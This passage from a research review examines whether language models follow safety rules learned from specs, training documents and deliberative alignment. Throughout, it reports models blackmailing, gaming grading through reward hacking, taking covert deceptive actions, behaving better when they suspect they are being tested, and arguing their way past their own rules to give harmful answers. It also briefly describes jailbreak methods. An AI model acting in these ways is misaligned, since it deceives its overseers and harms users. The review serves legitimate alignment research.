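When an agent declines to blackmail someone, it may have applied a rule, or the training documents may have made it generally better behaved. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit the second explanation at least as well. Training on stories about ordinary difficult conversations reduced blackmail, although the stories contained no relevant rule for the model to retrieve. In OpenAI's tests of chat behaviour, documents about badly behaved AIs often improved conduct about as much as documents about good ones, which suggests that exposure to the subject alone had an effect.

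In a more direct check, Khursheed and colleagues taught models the constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, the models taught the constitution gave harmful answers to 60 percent of these requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end. A model taught a version of the constitution without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the resistance did not come from that rule.

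The models trained on a constitution did mention the rule in their reasoning and considered whether it applied, but they interpreted it so narrowly that it did not prevent the harmful answers. They argued that their rules did not cover the request before 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One trained model described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Putting the constitution in the prompt did not restore the trained models' refusals.

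In other cases, the documents clearly taught models specific content. General good behaviour cannot explain why a model sets an oven to 450°F, or why two specs led to different preferences after identical demonstrations. But in those experiments, the task or question called for that content. None of the blackmail experiments compared cases the rule covers with cases it doesn't, so they can't show whether a model was applying the rule or was just more cautious in general.

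An agent's written reasoning gives some further evidence. After training on the advice conversations, Claude considered blackmail among five options and rejected it as a violation of its values, whereas before training it had often described the threat as justified by its goal. A principle seems to have affected the decision. But here too, a model can mention a rule without obeying it. A model that Baines and colleagues had trained on documents about a charter sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the more profitable option that violated it.

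## Rules described but not demonstrated, and the effect of later training

Most of the models in the previous section were also trained on demonstrations of the behaviour that the documents described. No developer can demonstrate everything in a long spec, so a model will be trained on some rules only as text. Later training may also reward behaviour that conflicts with those rules. Baines and colleagues studied both situations using *held-out rules*, which the training documents describe but the later demonstrations never show.

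### A charter for choosing crews

Their main experiments, called Dispatch, take place in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading voyages, or runs, to crews that have quoted a price. A charter determines every choice:

1. *Order.* The clerk deals with the most difficult run first. Ties go to the longer run, then to the lower docket number.
2. *Qualification.* A crew qualifies if its skill rating is at least the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs this week, and it has any specialty the run requires.
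3. *Precedence.* Among the qualified crews still available, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew with the most days since its last run, then the most recorded deferrals this quarter, then the lowest registry rank.

The charter doesn't mention price, so a clerk who always picks the cheapest crew will often break it.

In one demonstration, run R328 has a difficulty of 4 and requires a specialty in tide timing. All five crews have that specialty, and they are tied on runs this year, days since their last run, and deferrals.

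| Crew | Skill | Runs this week | Registry rank | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 2 | 8 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 1 | 27 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 1 | 7 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 0 | 19 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 2 | 34 | 890 |

Only Kest is skilled enough to qualify. A clerk who skipped Article 2 would find the crews tied on three comparisons in a row, then compare registry rank and wrongly send Ilyan. Kest is also the cheapest, so a model could learn from this example either to follow the charter or to save money. Baines and colleagues call such examples ambiguous.

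In one of the training documents, the deferral rule decides which crew gets run 882-A. Four qualified crews have each had 14 runs this year, the last one 18 days ago. Pearltide gets the run because it has four deferrals, while the others have three, two and one. A human operator tries to send Foxstar because of its low registry rank, and a supervisor corrects the mistake.

The deferral rule matters here only because the two earlier comparisons tied, so it is a rule for an intermediate step. It is easier to notice than the rule about archive_07, because the docket lists every crew's deferrals and choosing a crew is the whole task. But in most experiments the model had to reply with a single line, such as "Assignment: R328=Kest", so it had to work through the articles without writing anything down.

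### Five demonstrated rules and two held-out rules

Baines and colleagues generated manuals, incident reports, newspaper articles and other documents about all seven rules in Articles 2 and 3. They trained base models on these documents mixed with ordinary text, gave them brief instruction training, and fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments. Five of the rules decided these assignments, but the weekly limit and the deferral rule never did. They also trained a control model on ordinary text alone before the same fine-tuning.

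In the test of held-out rules, every demonstration showed the clerk choosing the charter's crew over a cheaper one. The table shows how often the models then chose the charter's crew.

| | GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion weights) | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rules, control | 98% | 96% |
| Demonstrated rules, charter documents | 98% | 98% |
| Held-out rules, control | 19% | 26% |
| Held-out rules, charter documents | 53% | 37% |

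The documents added almost nothing for the demonstrated rules, but for the held-out rules they added 34 percentage points in GLM and 11 in Gemma. A description alone can therefore influence a choice that comes several comparisons into a procedure, though GLM still got nearly half of the held-out cases wrong. The control's scores presumably come from picking the right crew by chance.

Forgetting probably doesn't explain the errors. When asked how it would pick a crew, a GLM model trained on the charter documents could list all seven rules in the right order, including the two that no demonstration had shown. The single-line format doesn't make the task impossible either, because the same models applied the demonstrated rules almost perfectly in that format.

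About half of the charter documents applied the rules to a specific case, as the memo on run 882-A does. For the two held-out rules, Baines and colleagues replaced these documents with an equal amount of text that discussed the rules without applying them. The benefit shrank in both models, "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. The phrase could mean either the share lost or the share that remained, so GLM kept either about 9 or about 25 of its 34 points.

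Even the replacement documents did more than state the rules. One memo about the deferral rule includes a brief example, in which a crew with three deferrals comes before a crew with one. Stating the rule alone may therefore have contributed less than these figures suggest.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the worked cases for every rule and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on ambiguous assignments only. When the charter's crew and the cheapest crew differed, the control chose the charter's crew 22 percent of the time. The full set of documents raised this to 65 percent, and the set without worked cases to 37 percent.

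### An invented version of Python

Baines and colleagues repeated the test with "Python 4", a fictional successor to the Python programming language. The models read about all eight of its rules, then trained on solutions to programming problems that used only the four held-in rules. Two of these are that every line ends with two semicolons and that functions cannot return values. The held-out rules include writing AND and OR in capitals and putting underscores in large numbers, as in 12_000.

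The table shows how often the models used each group of rules on short questions, each designed to call for one rule. Larger models received more documents.

| Model | Rules | No examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Demonstrated | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| | Held out | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Demonstrated | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| | Held out | 60% | 59% | 24% |
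| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| | Held out | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The left-hand column is evidence that models can apply rules they were taught as statements. GLM used the held-out rules in three quarters of the questions, while control models used them about 1 percent of the time or less, so GLM had learned to use them from documents alone. But the documents often contained snippets of code, so the models had seen the rules in use.

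Fine-tuning then made the models use the held-out rules less, although no example contradicted those rules. This is likely because the examples taught the models that Python 4 code usually looks like ordinary Python with four changes. If the same thing happens with behaviour, demonstrating most of a spec could make a model follow the remaining rules less.

The models also solved longer programming problems whose reference solutions used a held-out rule, and their success rose with more documents and more examples. However, nearly all the correct programs avoided the held-out features. For example, a model would multiply two matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator. The rise in success is therefore weak evidence that the models were applying the rules.

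This is one of the few cases where the same trained rules appear both in direct questions and in a larger task, and the models used them far less in the larger task. However, a workaround is not always a violation. Python 4 permits the nested lists, so a model that uses them has only overlooked a convenience, whereas an agent that deletes archive_07 without approval has broken a rule.

### 164 examples that favour profit

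To test how well the documents' effect survives later training, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM on 8,192 ambiguous assignments, then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of them (2 percent) replaced. In one version the replacements showed the clerk choosing the cheapest crew over the charter's crew, and in another they showed the opposite. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the trained model followed the charter.

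| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |

The documents had a large effect when nothing in the demonstrations contradicted the charter. A handful of examples favouring profit almost eliminated this effect, and five times as much training on the documents barely helped. In a model trained on no documents about the charter, 164 examples favouring it raised the result to 77 percent. Gemma 3 27B reached 85 percent with such examples and no documents, compared with 75 percent with documents and no such examples.

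The result is less strange than the 2 percent figure suggests. The other 98 percent of the examples fitted both motives, so every example that distinguished between them favoured profit. But the charter also lost most of its influence in a mixture where 10 percent of the examples favoured each motive, so the lack of opposing examples only partly explains the result.

The models showed no sign of the change in conversation, so interviewing them would have given a developer no reason to distrust either one. The GLM model trained on the 164 profit examples knew the charter about as well as the model trained without them, and was about as likely to say it preferred following rules to making money. One question was about a supplier who was owed the next order under a fairness policy when another supplier was cheaper.

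Baines and colleagues told Gemma models trained on the charter documents either to act as AI dispatchers or to follow the charter, without listing its rules. Neither instruction made a significant difference, but putting the full rules in the prompt did. The models could not reliably turn the name of a document in their training data into a sequence of decisions. Failure to recognise that the charter applied can't explain this, because the second instruction told them to follow it.

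The effect of the documents was more robust in a test with agents. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' email experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, replacing some demonstrations with responses that opposed the spec. When 2 percent of the demonstrations opposed the spec, the model trained on documents about the spec misbehaved in 31 percent of runs, up from 6 percent, while the model without documents misbehaved in 65 percent. At 20 percent, the model with documents did no better than the original model before either kind of training. Qwen3-32B did not reach that point until 80 percent of its demonstrations opposed the spec.

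### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

The earlier models had learned by imitation and answered immediately. Baines and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights. They started with a public model that could already reason and added the changes from document training. They rewarded it only on ambiguous dockets, so choosing profit over the charter never increased its reward. When they trained it to answer without reasoning, it ended up only 8 percentage points more likely than the control to follow the charter, and both usually chose the cheapest crew.

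The model still often failed to follow the charter when it reasoned in writing. The documents made it moderately more likely to follow the charter before reinforcement learning, but this advantage shrank slightly during it. In its chain of thought, the model often used the charter's concepts to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted it, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them, because both failures would look alike in the final answer. The model might have remembered the qualification tests but forgotten the tie-breaks, and so used price to choose among the remaining crews, or it might have remembered every rule and chosen the cheapest crew anyway.

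The reasoning version of the Python 4 experiment gave slightly more encouraging results. Gemma 4 31B was trained by reinforcement learning while reasoning and running its own code, with error messages reworded to reveal no rules. Its use of held-out rules rose instead of falling, but levelled off at around 20 percent, while its use of demonstrated rules passed 70 percent. The model very rarely used the held-out rules at the start, which may partly explain the rise.

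Baines and colleagues tested whether the narrow response format caused their findings. Training on ten differently worded responses for each type of prompt made no major difference. Adding phrases such as "AI dispatch clerk online" to the demonstrations, or mentioning the charter in them, had no strong effect either.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

OpenAI's negative result on alignment midtraining also concerns what survives later training, but the documents used contained stories rather than rules. *Alignment Pretraining* built them from 2,671 questions in which an AI must choose between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's. For each question, the researchers generated thousands of research papers, news reports, film summaries and similar texts about AIs that chose well in comparable situations.

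These texts made up about 1 percent of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion weights, and they reduced the rate at which it made bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. On questions for which no texts existed, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had not just memorised answers. All of these questions offered two options, one plainly worse, which made it easy to see that a moral choice was at stake.

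OpenAI found the same pattern on such questions, with smaller differences, but the pattern did not hold elsewhere. In seven tests of conversation, the model trained on stories about good AIs clearly outperformed the one trained on stories about bad AIs only in a blackmail scenario. It did worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, it was the least likely of the three models to falsify logs but did worst on a task that required checking long documents.

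OpenAI lists two options it had not tried: training on documents that teach knowledge of a spec, and training on demonstrations of reasoning about one. *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to stated rules. Baines and colleagues report that the method helped in several settings, but that after fine-tuning it helped less when a model had to resist pressure or handle a conflict. An agent working with a nearly full drive while an employee waits faces that kind of situation.

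### New associations and old habits

Documents may be better at creating a new association than at breaking an old one. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning often start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Inoculation prompting can stop this spread by adding a sentence to the training prompt that says the hacking is acceptable.

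Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view, defending it in debates and judging its own hacked solutions more favourably. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time.

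The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour and apparently made it worse. Models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, which included a test that gave the model an opportunity to frame a colleague. Cheating models that had not read them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and bad behaviour more than they changed the meaning of cheating.

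For comparison, they trained a model on documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, a connection the model had not previously made. After learning to cheat, this model more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. So documents could affect what the model learned from later training when they did not have to overcome a strong association.

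O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token with no earlier meaning to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave in a "quarantine" mode marked by that token, but nowhere else. Then they fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, a model with 120 billion weights gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model not trained on the documents.

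The rule had an effect, but its boundary did not hold reliably. Prompts that only resembled those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Inoculation prompting, which needed no documents, worked at least as well. The documents were also largely annotated example conversations, so they demonstrated the rule as well as stating it.

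These results complicate the lesson from two-hop questions, that a rule about a familiar thing should be easier to use than one about a newly coined category. Models also learn habits for dealing with familiar things during pretraining. For example, pretraining text contains many clean-ups that end with someone deleting the oldest and largest folder, so a rule against deleting it has to override that habit. A rule to label such folders would conflict with the habit less.

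### Prohibitions

Many safety rules forbid something, but Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation neglect* that models can fail to learn negations in training. If this applies to instructions, a model that reads "the assistant does not delete customer records" thousands of times may mostly learn to associate the assistant with deleting them.

It is unknown whether this applies to prohibitions. Unlike the denial of a fact, a prohibition usually comes with a description of what happens when someone breaks it and what to do instead. That extra text could convey the rule even if the word "not" has little effect. Dispatch doesn't settle this, because Baines and colleagues had their charter documents written to state what clerks do, without deliberately naming and rejecting the rule of choosing the cheapest crew.

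The Python 4 rule against returning values is a partial example. GLM followed this rule on 75 percent of the relevant questions before it had seen any demonstrations. But the documents also told programmers where to put the result instead, so the model could have learned the replacement without learning the prohibition. A cautious developer might also tell the model what to do, as in "before deleting customer records, get written approval", which also puts the trigger before the response.

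### Whether laboratories' methods would work better

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they used few model families, trained most versions only once, and relied mainly on a setting much simpler than real cases. Their instruction training also used only about a tenth as many tokens as the full open pipeline from which they took the data, and it left out the later stages in which developers add reasoning and human feedback. They expect leading developers to have more effective methods than the public ones used in the study.

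Jose and Stastny also concede that companies probably train on far more text about their constitutions than the 200 million tokens used in *Shallow Beliefs*, and that a larger or better-designed set of documents might change what a model learns later. The training in *Shallow Beliefs* also updated only a small set of added weights. The benefit of Anthropic's constitutional documents did last through reinforcement learning, though in a favourable test.

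The reply is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it while companies keep their methods private. Better documents would also have to withstand later training that conflicts with them. Larger companies face this problem too, since their demonstrations and reward signals cover thousands of tasks, and some very likely reward finishing a job over following a rule. In Dispatch, increasing the documents from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raised charter-following after conflicting training by only four percentage points.

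### Rules needed at different steps

No published experiment appears to vary only whether a stated rule is needed at the first step of a task or a later one. The closest is a study of company policies by Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025). They generated artificial policies in which an agent had to work through nested conditions to find the right values for an action, and varied the nesting depth from one to three.

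Deeper nesting reduced success even when the agent had the policy in its prompt. On tasks that required twelve values, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 71 to 11 percent. Liu and colleagues also removed the policy from the prompt and trained models on thousands of complete examples with written reasoning. Performance still dropped by as much as 46 percent as nesting increased from one level to three. A rule nested under other conditions is therefore hard to apply whether it is in the weights or the prompt.

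However, depth differs from position because an agent that faces three nested conditions makes more decisions and so has more chances to go wrong, even if it handles each rule equally well. Liu and colleagues also put the policy's identifier in the prompt, which indicated which policy to recall, but the agent in the server task gets no such hint.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) uses retrieval to provide new rules partway through an answer. The model learns to produce a search marker when it needs another rule, and the system uses the model's internal state at that point to select rules from a supplied collection. The model therefore has to notice when it needs a rule, but it does not have to remember the rule's text. However, it learns where to search from training answers that contain the markers, so it has had demonstrations of noticing, which an agent given only a stated rule would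 have to do unprompted.

Researchers could use the Dispatch charter to test directly whether a model is less likely to apply a rule that it must reach through earlier steps. The charter's held-out rules come at different points, the weekly limit during qualification and the deferral rule third among the tie-breaks, but they also differ in content, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of position. Researchers could instead train two models on charters that differ only in the order of the tie-breaks, with deferrals first in one and third in the other, and leave the deferral rule out of the demonstrations for both. If the model with deferrals third followed that rule less often on dockets where it decides the outcome, the difference would measure the effect of the earlier steps.

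## Training models to reason over the rules before they answer

In the Dispatch experiments, a model could list every rule in its charter and still get nearly half of the undemonstrated cases wrong when it had to reply in a single line. Deliberative alignment trains a model to write down the relevant rule before it answers. OpenAI introduced the method in December 2024 and used it on its o-series reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

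### Taking the spec out of the prompt

Earlier safety training used written rules without showing them to the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and in constitutional AI another model does the rating. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that both methods use the spec only to produce ratings, so the model has to work out the rules from a large number of examples. Deliberative alignment puts the rules' text into the training data:

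1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It collects prompts and labels each with a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. Each category has its own spec.
3. It adds the category's spec to the prompt, and the model reasons about the spec and answers.
4. A judge, which is another model that can see the spec, scores the reasoning and answers. OpenAI discards the poor ones.
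5. OpenAI deletes the spec from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts without the spec, and a judge that can see the spec provides the reward.

The model first generates a chain of thought and an answer from a spec and a prompt. Fine-tuning then teaches it to produce both from the prompt alone. Because the chain of thought cites the spec, the model can only learn to predict the chain of thought by storing the relevant parts of the spec in its weights.

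Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to delete the files of a former client. The assistant has the company's policy in its prompt, so it writes that deleting customer records needs written approval, points out that the employee hasn't provided any, and asks for it. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the rest of the example. Because the example states the rule and also shows the assistant following it, deliberative alignment doesn't strictly teach rules as statements, and we can't tell from its success what the statement alone would have achieved.

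### From o1 to small open models

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests. One of the harmless questions was how to kill a Python process, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). OpenAI also reported that the training carried over well to safety scenarios unlike those used in training.

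Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, removed parts of the training procedure to see what each contributed. They found that fine-tuning on the reasoning gave the model a strong initial tendency to think through the spec, and that reinforcement learning then refined this thinking. The essay *On Deliberative Alignment* cautions that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that did not reason about policies, so new attacks could target the reasoning.

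OpenAI did not release its training data, but Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *STAR-1*. They wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 apply them to about 41,000 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each result on its safety, its logic and whether it applied only the relevant rules. Only 2,368 results got full marks on all three, and the researchers kept 1,000 of them. Fine-tuning a reasoning model with seven billion weights on these examples raised its share of safe answers from 45 to 93 percent, while its average score on reasoning tests fell from 60.4 to 57.4 percent. Models without training in long reasoning benefited less reliably.

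A thousand examples can't teach a long spec in much detail. The models presumably knew from pretraining that helping with fraud is wrong, and mainly learned to consider such things before answering. A company's own rule about approvals would need more teaching, because the model couldn't fill in the details from general knowledge.

Models may have better uses for their written reasoning than going through a detailed list of rules. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models in three ways on 500 harmful requests. One version of each model learned to give a fixed refusal, another to reason over detailed rules, and the third to reason from a simple principle and worked cases. The table gives the average harmfulness of their answers, from 0 to 100, under two kinds of jailbreak. In the first, another model repeatedly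 rewrites the request, and in the second, the request states a false purpose.

| Training | Llama 3, rewriting | Llama 3, misrepresentation | Deepthought, rewriting | Deepthought, misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 38.4 | 16.5 | 69.3 | 40.3 |
| Fixed refusal | 32.0 | 8.0 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning over detailed rules | 33.9 | 13.6 | 67.5 | 28.9 |
| Reasoning from a principle and cases | 27.5 | 10.6 | 66.0 | 24.6 |

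The cases did better than the rules in every column, though sometimes only slightly. The fixed refusal often did best, but it made the models refuse many harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list leads a model to check a request against the listed hazards and overlook hazards that aren't on it. Their comparison left out reinforcement learning and used far smaller models than o1, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's full procedure. It is consistent with the Dispatch result that worked cases help a model use a rule.

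Jin and colleagues also put the detailed rules in the prompt and told the models to reason over them. Under the rewriting attack, harmfulness fell from 69 to 41 in Deepthought, a reasoning model, but rose from 38 to 64 in Llama 3 8B, which is not a reasoning model. Writing out reasoning about the rules helps only if the model can reason competently about what it writes.

### Recall as a written step

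Deliberative alignment avoids several problems that limit latent reasoning. Once the model has written the rule down, the order of its layers no longer matters, and it can combine the rule with the case since both are now text.

The order of the training text also helps to avoid the reversal curse. The prompt always comes first and the rule follows in the chain of thought, so the model is trained to go from a case to the rule, which is the direction it needs when working through a task.

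A model trained this way still has to write out the rule each time. In the biography experiments, training a model on answers that first wrote out the relevant fact did little to improve its answers when it didn't write the fact out.

OpenAI published an example in which the prompt's visible wording didn't point to the relevant rule, which came up only partway through the reasoning. A user sent o1 a message in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model to respond without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message and found a request for a way to hide payments from the police. It then wrote "Let's check the policy", concluded that the user wanted help breaking the law, and refused.

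This resembles an agent opening the manifest of archive_07. But o1 had an advantage because it was deciding how to answer a user, and it had been trained to consult the policy in that situation. The agent reads the manifest while deciding which command to run next.

### Rules attached to the request

In step 2 of the procedure, the prompt's category determines which spec the model reasons about. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this step when describing the training of GPT-5, which is that every prompt has a safety category and each category has a spec. The assumption suits a chatbot because a question's topic, such as weapons, is usually clear from the first sentence.

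A request to free 40 GB on a server has no such category. A developer who generated training data from it would have no reason to insert the rule about customer records, so the model would learn to start the job without thinking about approval. The agent would have to consider approval partway through the job, when the manifest appears in a tool's output after several actions. The original tests of deliberative alignment measured refusals and jailbreaks, so they don't show whether models do this.

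Even in chat, the wording of a request can determine whether a model recalls the relevant policy. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3's published reasoning went straight to the calculations and a full answer. The second asked for the same information but sounded more like a request for instructions, and o3 recalled a policy on weapons and refused. The policy was in o3's weights, but only the second wording led o3 to write it down. Yuan and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how common the failure was. A model may misread a manifest that lists only client_id and invoice_date as easily as o3 misread the engineering version.

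For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the fine-tuning on spec-based reasoning but changed the reward. It now multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, where it previously rewarded a correct decision to comply or refuse. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, this change made a model safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

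Judging the output should suit agents better than judging the request, since the risky output in the server task is a delete command. However, the two models that supply the scores receive only the prompt and the final response. If an agent deleted archive_07 and reported that it had freed 46 GB, they would have little basis for a low score. Training for agents would also have to score the actions taken between the prompt and the final response.

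*Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes making the decision to consult the rules a separate action. The model can call a tool that supplies the safety rules, then continue reasoning with them in its context. The reason given is that training on reasoning that always cites explicit rules teaches a model to associate remembering a rule with refusing. Reinforcement learning made the model favour looking up the rules, so the method adjusts the rewards to counteract this.

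An agent could look up the rules at any step. Each lookup would leave a record, so a developer could see when the agent had read the manifest but never looked up the rules. The agent would still have to notice that it needed them.

### A test with agents and covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, applied deliberative alignment to agents. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), they aimed to reduce *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They wrote a short spec that prohibits covert actions and strategic deception. It also tells the model to report violations, treat an action as prohibited when in doubt, and accept no justification for an exception. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read the spec and reason about it before acting.

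The tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them independently of the training environments, using different methods.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | Not specified | 31.4% | 14.2% |

In the new environments, the trained models quoted principles from the spec and used them to decide what to do. This is the best evidence that deliberative alignment can affect steps that a request doesn't mention, since nobody asks an agent to conceal something from its user. The finding also fits *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which demonstrations with spec-based reasoning reduced harmful actions by email agents, though much more in one model than in the other.

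But a rule against deception is easier to recognise as relevant than a rule about customer records. An agent can delete archive_07 without realising that the folder is special, whereas an agent that deliberately distorts a report must already have noticed something it would rather not disclose. That is a strong cue for a rule about honesty. The spec was also short and applied to every task, so the models didn't have to pick one rule out of hundreds.

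OpenAI's main concern was that the models might have recognised the tests. Models often remarked in their reasoning that someone was probably evaluating them, and they did so more after the training. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited such remarks out of the reasoning and decreased when they added them. Part of the reduction in covert actions after training may therefore come from models behaving well when they suspect a test. Ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities also made the models more aware of being evaluated, so the problem isn't specific to this method.

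The chat results partly support the concern. Deception fell by only about half in these conversations, which resembled real use and included cases where a model claims to have fixed a user's code but hasn't. OpenAI warns against comparing this figure directly with the others, because it measured deception differently here, and it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. Rare but serious failures also remained in the agent tests.

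### Behaviour left over from the base model

A model can learn to reason about rules and still sometimes act as it did before. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on reasoning from several larger teacher models. The teachers had the relevant policies in their prompts when they reasoned about harmful requests, but the policies were removed for the students' training. A larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student.

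They then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a student had failed on the first try, more than half of its eight responses were safe, so the student had not simply failed to learn the rule. Even the unsafe responses usually contained some reasoning.

To trace the unsafe responses, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before the training. For a text of L tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' predictions:

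D = (1/L) × Σ KL(p_trained ‖ p_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the sum runs over every token. D was lower for unsafe responses, which suggests that they came from habits the training had not changed. Comparing the two models' internal states at the last token separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly than D did. Successful attacks fell by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks when the method chose, from the eight responses, the one whose state was least like the base model's. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22 to 48 percent.

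Similarity to the base model doesn't prove that the base model caused the failure. Training taught the students a distinctive way of discussing policies, so a response with little of that discussion would look more like the base model, whatever the reason it was missing. The selection method also lowered scores on a mathematics test by 8 percent and on a general knowledge test by 11 percent. The students were small and were trained through a limited set of added weights. They learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's method can use a model's own.

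Such variation matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a long task may give an agent many chances to break a rule. If an agent handles each relevant step correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 such steps without a violation about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰).

### Arguing the rule away

Written reasoning can also help a model find a reason not to follow a rule. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights after training on harmless mathematics, science or coding problems. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to 60 to 95 percent, although no user had tried to trick them.

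In a substantial share of these failures, the model justified helping by assuming, for instance, that the user was a security professional or that the situation was fictional, when nothing in the request suggested either. In more than 85 percent of such cases, it had already written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, several of the models tested could still classify the requests as unsafe with 95 to 99 percent accuracy.

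Yong and Bach trace this to two changes inside the network. They identified one direction in its internal activity that tracked willingness to comply and another that tracked how harmful the request seemed. Training on mathematics and science problems made one model much more willing to comply from the outset, and each excuse increased that willingness further. To test the effect of an excuse, they regenerated single sentences while keeping all the earlier reasoning the same. An excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while a replacement sentence without an excuse changed both by 0.2 or less. When they artificially raised perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model often refused the request.

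The same explanation may apply to Khursheed and colleagues' models, which could discuss their rule against harm and still decide that a shiv didn't count. An agent at archive_07 could make excuses too, such as that someone must have approved the clean-up, or that records nobody has opened in two years are no longer really customer records. The agent's task is legitimate, unlike the requests in this study, so such assumptions would sound more plausible. OpenAI's rule that no justification can override the ban on covert actions is meant to prevent this kind of reasoning.

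The reasoning training for these models had not taught them to reason about safety. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science problems used to train one model, it refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37 percent of its safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model had become less compliant overall, so it no longer acted on the excuses it wrote. The 50 examples probably changed this general disposition more than the model's knowledge of any rule.

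A developer can't always detect a failure by reading the reasoning, either. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning and answers of 15 models separately, on about 41,000 prompts per model. In every model, the reasoning was on average slightly more harmful than the answers, by at most 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They also found cases where harmless-looking reasoning led to a seriously harmful answer. A missed rule would look similar in an agent's log, such as a sensible discussion of disk space followed by a deletion.

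### Safety reasoning with nothing written

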